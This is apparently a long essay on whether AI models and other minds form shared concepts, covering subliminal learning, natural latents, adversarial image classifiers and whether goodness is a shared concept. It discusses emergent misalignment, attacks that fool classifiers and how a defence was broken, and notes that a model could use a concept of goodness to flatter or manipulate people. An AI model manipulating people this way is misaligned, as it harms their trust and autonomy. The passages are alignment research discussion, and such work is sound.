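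The fine-tuning method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. Transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential.

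### Common concepts, late additions and accidental links

Two models may both have a concept of cats but differ in which numbers they link to it. Nothing in human text favors a particular link, so the compression account correctly predicts that the links will vary. It is less clear why the links exist at all, since an ideal compressor would not use bits to store them.

Superposition may explain this, because equally good toy networks can overlap the same features in different ways. Hadley and Gultepe mention this compression as one possible source of the accidental connections. If they are right, a shortage of dimensions could lead models to keep the same common concepts but also create links between them that differ from model to model. Nobody has shown this for subliminal learning. One test would be to widen the layers of otherwise similar models and measure whether transfer through numbers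 between copies weakens.

The evidence on frequency is also indirect. Harm and truth are common in text, and methods for reading them transfer well between models, but the studies showing this did not measure how often each concept occurs in the training data. Emergent misalignment arises late in training, from a few thousand examples, and a specific direction for it has not transferred between model families. But emergent misalignment also varies within a single base model, so the developer's pretraining can't be the only source of the variation.

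Huang and colleagues' method of inserting invented tasks into training text could test the compression account directly. Researchers could insert an invented rule about which actions are forbidden, vary how often it appears, and train several models from different random starts at each frequency and size. They could then map the direction that represents the rule from one model to another, with random directions as controls, and test separately whether the rule can be read from the mapped direction and whether that direction changes behaviour. If the compression account is right, small models will share the rule when it is common and drop it when it is rare. Adding the rule only during fine-tuning would show whether late training makes a concept more specific to one model or only makes it rarer.

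## Whether human goodness is a concept that other minds would form

The language models compared so far all learned from human text, so their agreement about truth or harm doesn't show that a mind with a different history would form the same concepts. The question matters most for goodness. If almost any capable learner forms the human concept of goodness, developers could hope to find it inside an AI system and aim the system at it. If only learners that resemble people form it, an AI's concept could match ours in familiar cases and differ from it in unfamiliar ones. Two hypotheses predict shared concepts, one because of the structure of the world and the other because of the pressures on the learner.

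### Summaries of what matters at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts. The first is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a few properties, so a short summary is enough to predict their effects. The second is that many kinds of mind learn to use the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries include the concepts people use in everyday thought. Even *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a post that argues against the hypothesis, defines a natural abstraction as one that a wide variety of cognitive systems should arrive at.

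The standard example is a gas in a sealed container. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Even a small region contains so many molecules that its measured temperature is almost exactly the same as anywhere else in the container. Collisions quickly scramble other information about the molecules. Once an observer knows the temperature, the exact state of the molecules on the left reveals practically nothing more about those on the right. Anything that has to predict one part of the gas from another therefore needs only the temperature.

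*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, applies the same reasoning to a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction, but not how each hair moves, because noise washes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. Animals with quite different goals would need the same summary of the cat.

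They also point out that the hypothesis depends on the usable abstractions being roughly discrete, which is less obvious. Any patch of a turning gear reveals both its speed of rotation and its temperature, so it also reveals every weighted mixture of the two. If these mixtures were equally usable as concepts, each mind might adopt a slightly different one. According to the hypothesis, minds settle on speed and temperature. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer some indirect support in *Natural Latents*, noting that babies learn a word from a handful of examples. That is too few to pick out one meaning from a vast range, so babies must have narrowed the range before they heard the word.

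### Two conditions and a coin

Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell make the idea precise with what they call a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model infers instead of observing. It is natural over two or more parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given the latent, the parts are independent, so one part reveals nothing more about another.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough on its own to recover the latent.

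Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and someone flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Either batch alone almost certainly reveals which bias the coin has. Once the bias is known, the morning's flips don't help predict the afternoon's. The bias is therefore a natural latent over the two batches, while other summaries fail at least one of these two conditions.

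| Summary | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Which bias the coin has | Yes | Yes, almost certainly |
| Number of heads in the morning | Yes | No |
| That it is a coin | No | Yes |

Suppose two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about the flips. Alice thinks in terms of the bias, while Bob uses the morning's total, which is clumsier but also makes the batches independent. If Bob's total is 712, Alice's answer must be 70%, so anyone with Bob's concept can work out Alice's. Someone with only Alice's concept can't work out Bob's, because a bias of 70% is compatible with many totals.

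Wentworth and Lorell proved that this holds generally. Any summary that makes the two batches independent must contain everything they have in common. Each batch reveals the natural latent, so the latent is part of what they have in common, and every such summary determines it. The two also proved the converse. Bob could use the full record of the morning as his summary, or the full record of the afternoon. To guarantee that Alice's concept can be computed from whatever summary Bob chooses, it must be computable from each record alone, which is the redundancy condition. When both minds use natural latents over the same parts, each concept determines the other.

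The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts, make the same predictions about them, and each have a summary that fully accounts for the connection between the parts.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for this. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the question is which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. After seeing the second 1,000 flips, an observer still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average, almost entirely because of coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

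The majority, however, is too coarse to be a natural latent for this coin. By a rough calculation, the two batches carry about 3.9 bits of information about each other, and the majority accounts for only 0.9 of them. Recording the bias in ten equal steps leaves just 1 bit unexplained, but the second batch then leaves about 0.4 bits of doubt about which step the first one indicated. A finer summary does better on mediation and worse on redundancy, and this coin has no obvious level of detail at which to stop, unlike the coin with only two possible biases. Whether a concept is discrete thus depends on the part of the world it describes, and some concepts may be more like the second coin than the first.

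### Why capacity hardly enters the argument

These proofs don't limit how much Alice or Bob can store. Even if Bob memorised all 2,000 flips, Alice's concept could still be computed from what he knows. The agreement comes from redundancy in the world, since the morning and the afternoon carry the same information. On the compression account, by contrast, spare capacity removes the reason for two systems to keep the same things.

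Wentworth and Lorell use limited capacity to predict what minds will actually do, but not to work out what translation requires. Because a natural latent is the smallest summary that makes the parts independent, they expect systems that predict one thing from another through a narrow channel to represent natural latents often. For the coin with two possible biases, a network that receives the morning's flips and can pass on only one bit to predict the afternoon's should send the bias. The two accounts agree here. Wentworth and Lorell also give a second reason, which doesn't require a narrow channel. They argue that a system that must not depend on any single input will tend to track whatever many inputs reveal.

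If the channel is wide, a network could pass on the whole morning's record instead. An observer could then compute the bias from the representation, possibly by a complicated formula. Two such networks might share the concept in Wentworth and Lorell's sense and still score low on CKA, or even on CCA, which detects only linear relations.

### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner make a similar point with an example from cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If one mind stores a number and another stores the scrambled version, they hold the same information, but the second can't use it as the first does. A guarantee that a translation exists is therefore of little use if nobody can carry it out. Wentworth agreed, and said that the work had come to focus mainly on how minds encode abstractions.

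Their next objection is that whether information is redundant depends on how the world is divided into parts. For example, two particles might always be on the same side of a line. If an observer describes them by their two positions, the side can be worked out from either position, so it is redundant. If the observer instead uses their midpoint and the distance between them, the side can be worked out only from the midpoint, so it is no longer redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that causes act locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the universe. One of the critics doubted this, because the centre of mass of many particles is also a reasonable thing to describe.

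The early theorems also concerned infinite distances, whereas useful concepts apply at limited ones. The speed of a gear, for example, matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and the 2025 theorems largely answer it, since they apply to finite parts and give the size of the error. They don't settle the dispute over how to divide the world, because they assume both minds already agree on a division.

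The most important gap for the question of goodness is a lack of proof. When Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote, no theorem showed that minds under ordinary training pressures learn natural abstractions, or that the abstractions are discrete or low-dimensional. The mathematics treated all the redundant information as one block, without dividing it into separate concepts such as "tree" or "good". Wentworth mostly agreed, and admitted he had been overexcited when he described one of these claims as nearly proved. The critics also worried that an empirical hypothesis had produced few experiments after several years. Wentworth replied that he was trying to find the right theory quickly at that stage, with only small tests along the way. The 2025 paper adds a proof about translation but still gives only informal reasons why minds would converge.

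### Agreement that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026 that attributes shared concepts to the pressure to save bits, proposes a weaker view. It compares concepts to the body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which had very different ancestors but came to look alike because they all needed to swim fast. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, since squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different.

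On this view, learners form the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. Aliens should discover arithmetic and geometry, since they live under the same physics. If they were also about our size, they would probably have concepts such as containers and obstacles. They would share our concepts of money and promises only if they studied Earth. The post describes natural latents as one important source of agreement, but argues that agreement between similar learners doesn't prove that a concept belongs to the world. Such agreement may break when the architecture or the objective changes, or when something optimises hard against the concept.

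Its main example comes from image classifiers. A classifier trained on photographs usually agrees with people about which pictures show apples. But an attacker can alter each pixel of an apple picture so slightly that a person hardly notices, and the classifier will label it a toaster with high confidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, explain such failures as a mismatch between two rules for sorting pictures, one in human brains and one in the network. The rules agree in most cases, so ordinary tests don't reveal the difference, but an attacker searches for the cases where they disagree.

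These attacks often work on several separately trained classifiers at once but have no comparable effect on people. The classifiers therefore share part of a rule that people don't use. Agreement between AI systems, even on fine details, can't by itself show that they have the human concept.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two rules closer together by imitating human vision. Human eyes constantly make small movements and receive objects at varying sharpness, so they gave the classifier four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and added random shifts and noise. They also combined predictions from several of the network's layers, because an attack that changes the final layers' prediction from dog to car usually leaves the middle layers still predicting dog. When they then altered pictures to change the classifier's answer, the changes often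 made sense to people. In the examples that the LessWrong post picks out, the attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

The post concludes that learners trained on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their architecture makes them handle several scales at once. The stack of images still includes the full-resolution copy, so these classifiers were not short of information, and a shortage of capacity doesn't explain any shift toward more human concepts.

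Later tests weaken the example. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best models without special training against attacks correctly classified about 72% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10 and 48% from CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained models with the released code and designed a stronger attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

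| Pictures classified correctly | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89% | 64% |
| Standard attack | 62% | 48% |
| Stronger attack | 11% | 14% |

The defence had mostly made the weak points harder to find. Its random noise and method of combining layers hid the gradient that an attacker follows, and Zhang and colleagues got round this by attacking a simpler version of the model and averaging over the noise. Some, but not all, of the successful alterations looked meaningful to people. The example still supports the claim that agreement on ordinary pictures can hide a difference in concepts. It gives much less support to the claim that training on several resolutions removes the difference, because a concept can look human on inspection and still fail when an attacker searches hard for weak points.

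### Applying both views to goodness

People constantly praise, blame and justify themselves, so a system that predicts what they will write or do needs some grasp of what they consider good. On the compression account, the system would also devote plenty of bits to this concept because it is useful and comes up often.

An everyday concept can meet the two conditions for a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the example of dogs. Any random set of a thousand dogs shows roughly what dogs in general are like, and once those general properties are known, one set provides little further information about another. The same reasoning could apply to moral judgements. Ten thousand judgements drawn at random from human writing probably show much the same overall pattern as another ten thousand, so any mind that reads enough human writing might find that pattern.

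But the pattern it finds would describe what people call good, including where they disagree. The result also depends on the choice of parts, as in the example of the two particles. Suppose two communities both condemn cruelty but disagree about eating meat. A newcomer could learn the verdict on cruelty from either community, but would have to ask each one about meat. If the communities are the parts, the redundancy condition keeps the verdict on cruelty and drops the verdicts on meat. The concept sure to translate between minds may then contain less than any actual person's idea of goodness.

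Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how widely other minds would share the human concept of goodness. One reader, who finds natural abstractions plausible, guessed that the human concept of "good" isn't one, except perhaps for a mind whose task is to predict people. Another argued from evolutionary psychology that human moral instincts are adaptations of a clever primate living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, different human cultures should have similar ideas of goodness, but intelligent creatures that live socially like ants might not share them. A third asked whether we should therefore expect language models, which didn't develop as social primates, to have a substantially different concept.

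Language models are an intermediate case because they learn from the writing of social primates without having lived that life. A model rewarded for predicting text or pleasing raters has different stakes from a person who has to live with other people, much as the packing machine and the animal had different stakes in the same berries. The model and the person should still share the usual judgments about lying, theft and cruelty, but they are more likely to differ on rare or unprecedented cases, where training text offers little guidance. A powerful system that tries to produce as much "goodness" as possible may end up in such cases.

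*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* considers how the answer affects AI strategy. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have led some people to believe that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, handing important decisions to such systems is safer, and later human attempts to correct the systems could make them worse. If the concept is shared only under narrow conditions, it may work well until the stakes are high. In that case, further reinforcement learning would be risky because it could exploit the differences between the model's concept and ours. The post's author doesn't know which is true. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that even if human values aren't natural abstractions, many other human concepts might be, which would still make AI systems easier to interpret.

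Neither hypothesis implies that a mind with the concept of goodness will act on it. As another reader noted, people have concepts of both egoism and altruism, but their instincts don't make them completely egoistic or altruistic. A model could use an accurate concept of goodness to predict, flatter or manipulate people.

### Telling the two hypotheses apart

The same reader who doubted that goodness is natural also complained that the post never clearly explains how its hypothesis differs from Wentworth's, which also relies on pressures: the need to predict well and to use limited time and memory efficiently. Since nearly every mind faces these pressures, concepts that follow from them would be both natural and convergent. The two hypotheses differ on whether forming a concept also requires something else, such as a certain architecture, particular senses or a social life.

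Evidence from today's models can't easily decide this. For instance, both hypotheses predict that probes for truth will transfer between chat models, because the models have similar designs and learned from similar text. A test would have to change the learner while keeping the environment and the accuracy of the models' predictions fixed. Researchers could build a simulated world containing a quantity known to meet both conditions, like the temperature of the gas, and a social rule that matters only to some inhabitants. They could then train models with different architectures, senses and goals, and check whether the quantity and the rule can each be recovered from every model. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts that the quantity will be recoverable from any model that predicts the world well. If it can't be recovered from models with some architectures, even though they predict accurately,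 the convergent view gains support. The results for the social rule would indicate what to expect for goodness if goodness depends on a particular way of life.

In a second test, researchers could use optimisation to search for situations that one model rates as extremely good, then ask people and independently trained models to rate them. If their ratings rise along with the first model's, the concept is robust. If the ratings diverge as the search gets stronger, as happened with the apple and the toaster, the agreement was superficial. The other models would have to differ considerably from the first, because the same attacks often work on similar classifiers. The search would also have to be strong, because a weak one made Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifiers look far more robust than they were.

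A failure in this second test would not refute Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which apply only where two minds make the same predictions. An extreme search may lead to situations where they don't. The rating could also fail while the concept remains intact elsewhere in the model, as the dog did in the classifier's middle layers. But anyone who planned to rely on the model's judgement would have the same problem in either case.
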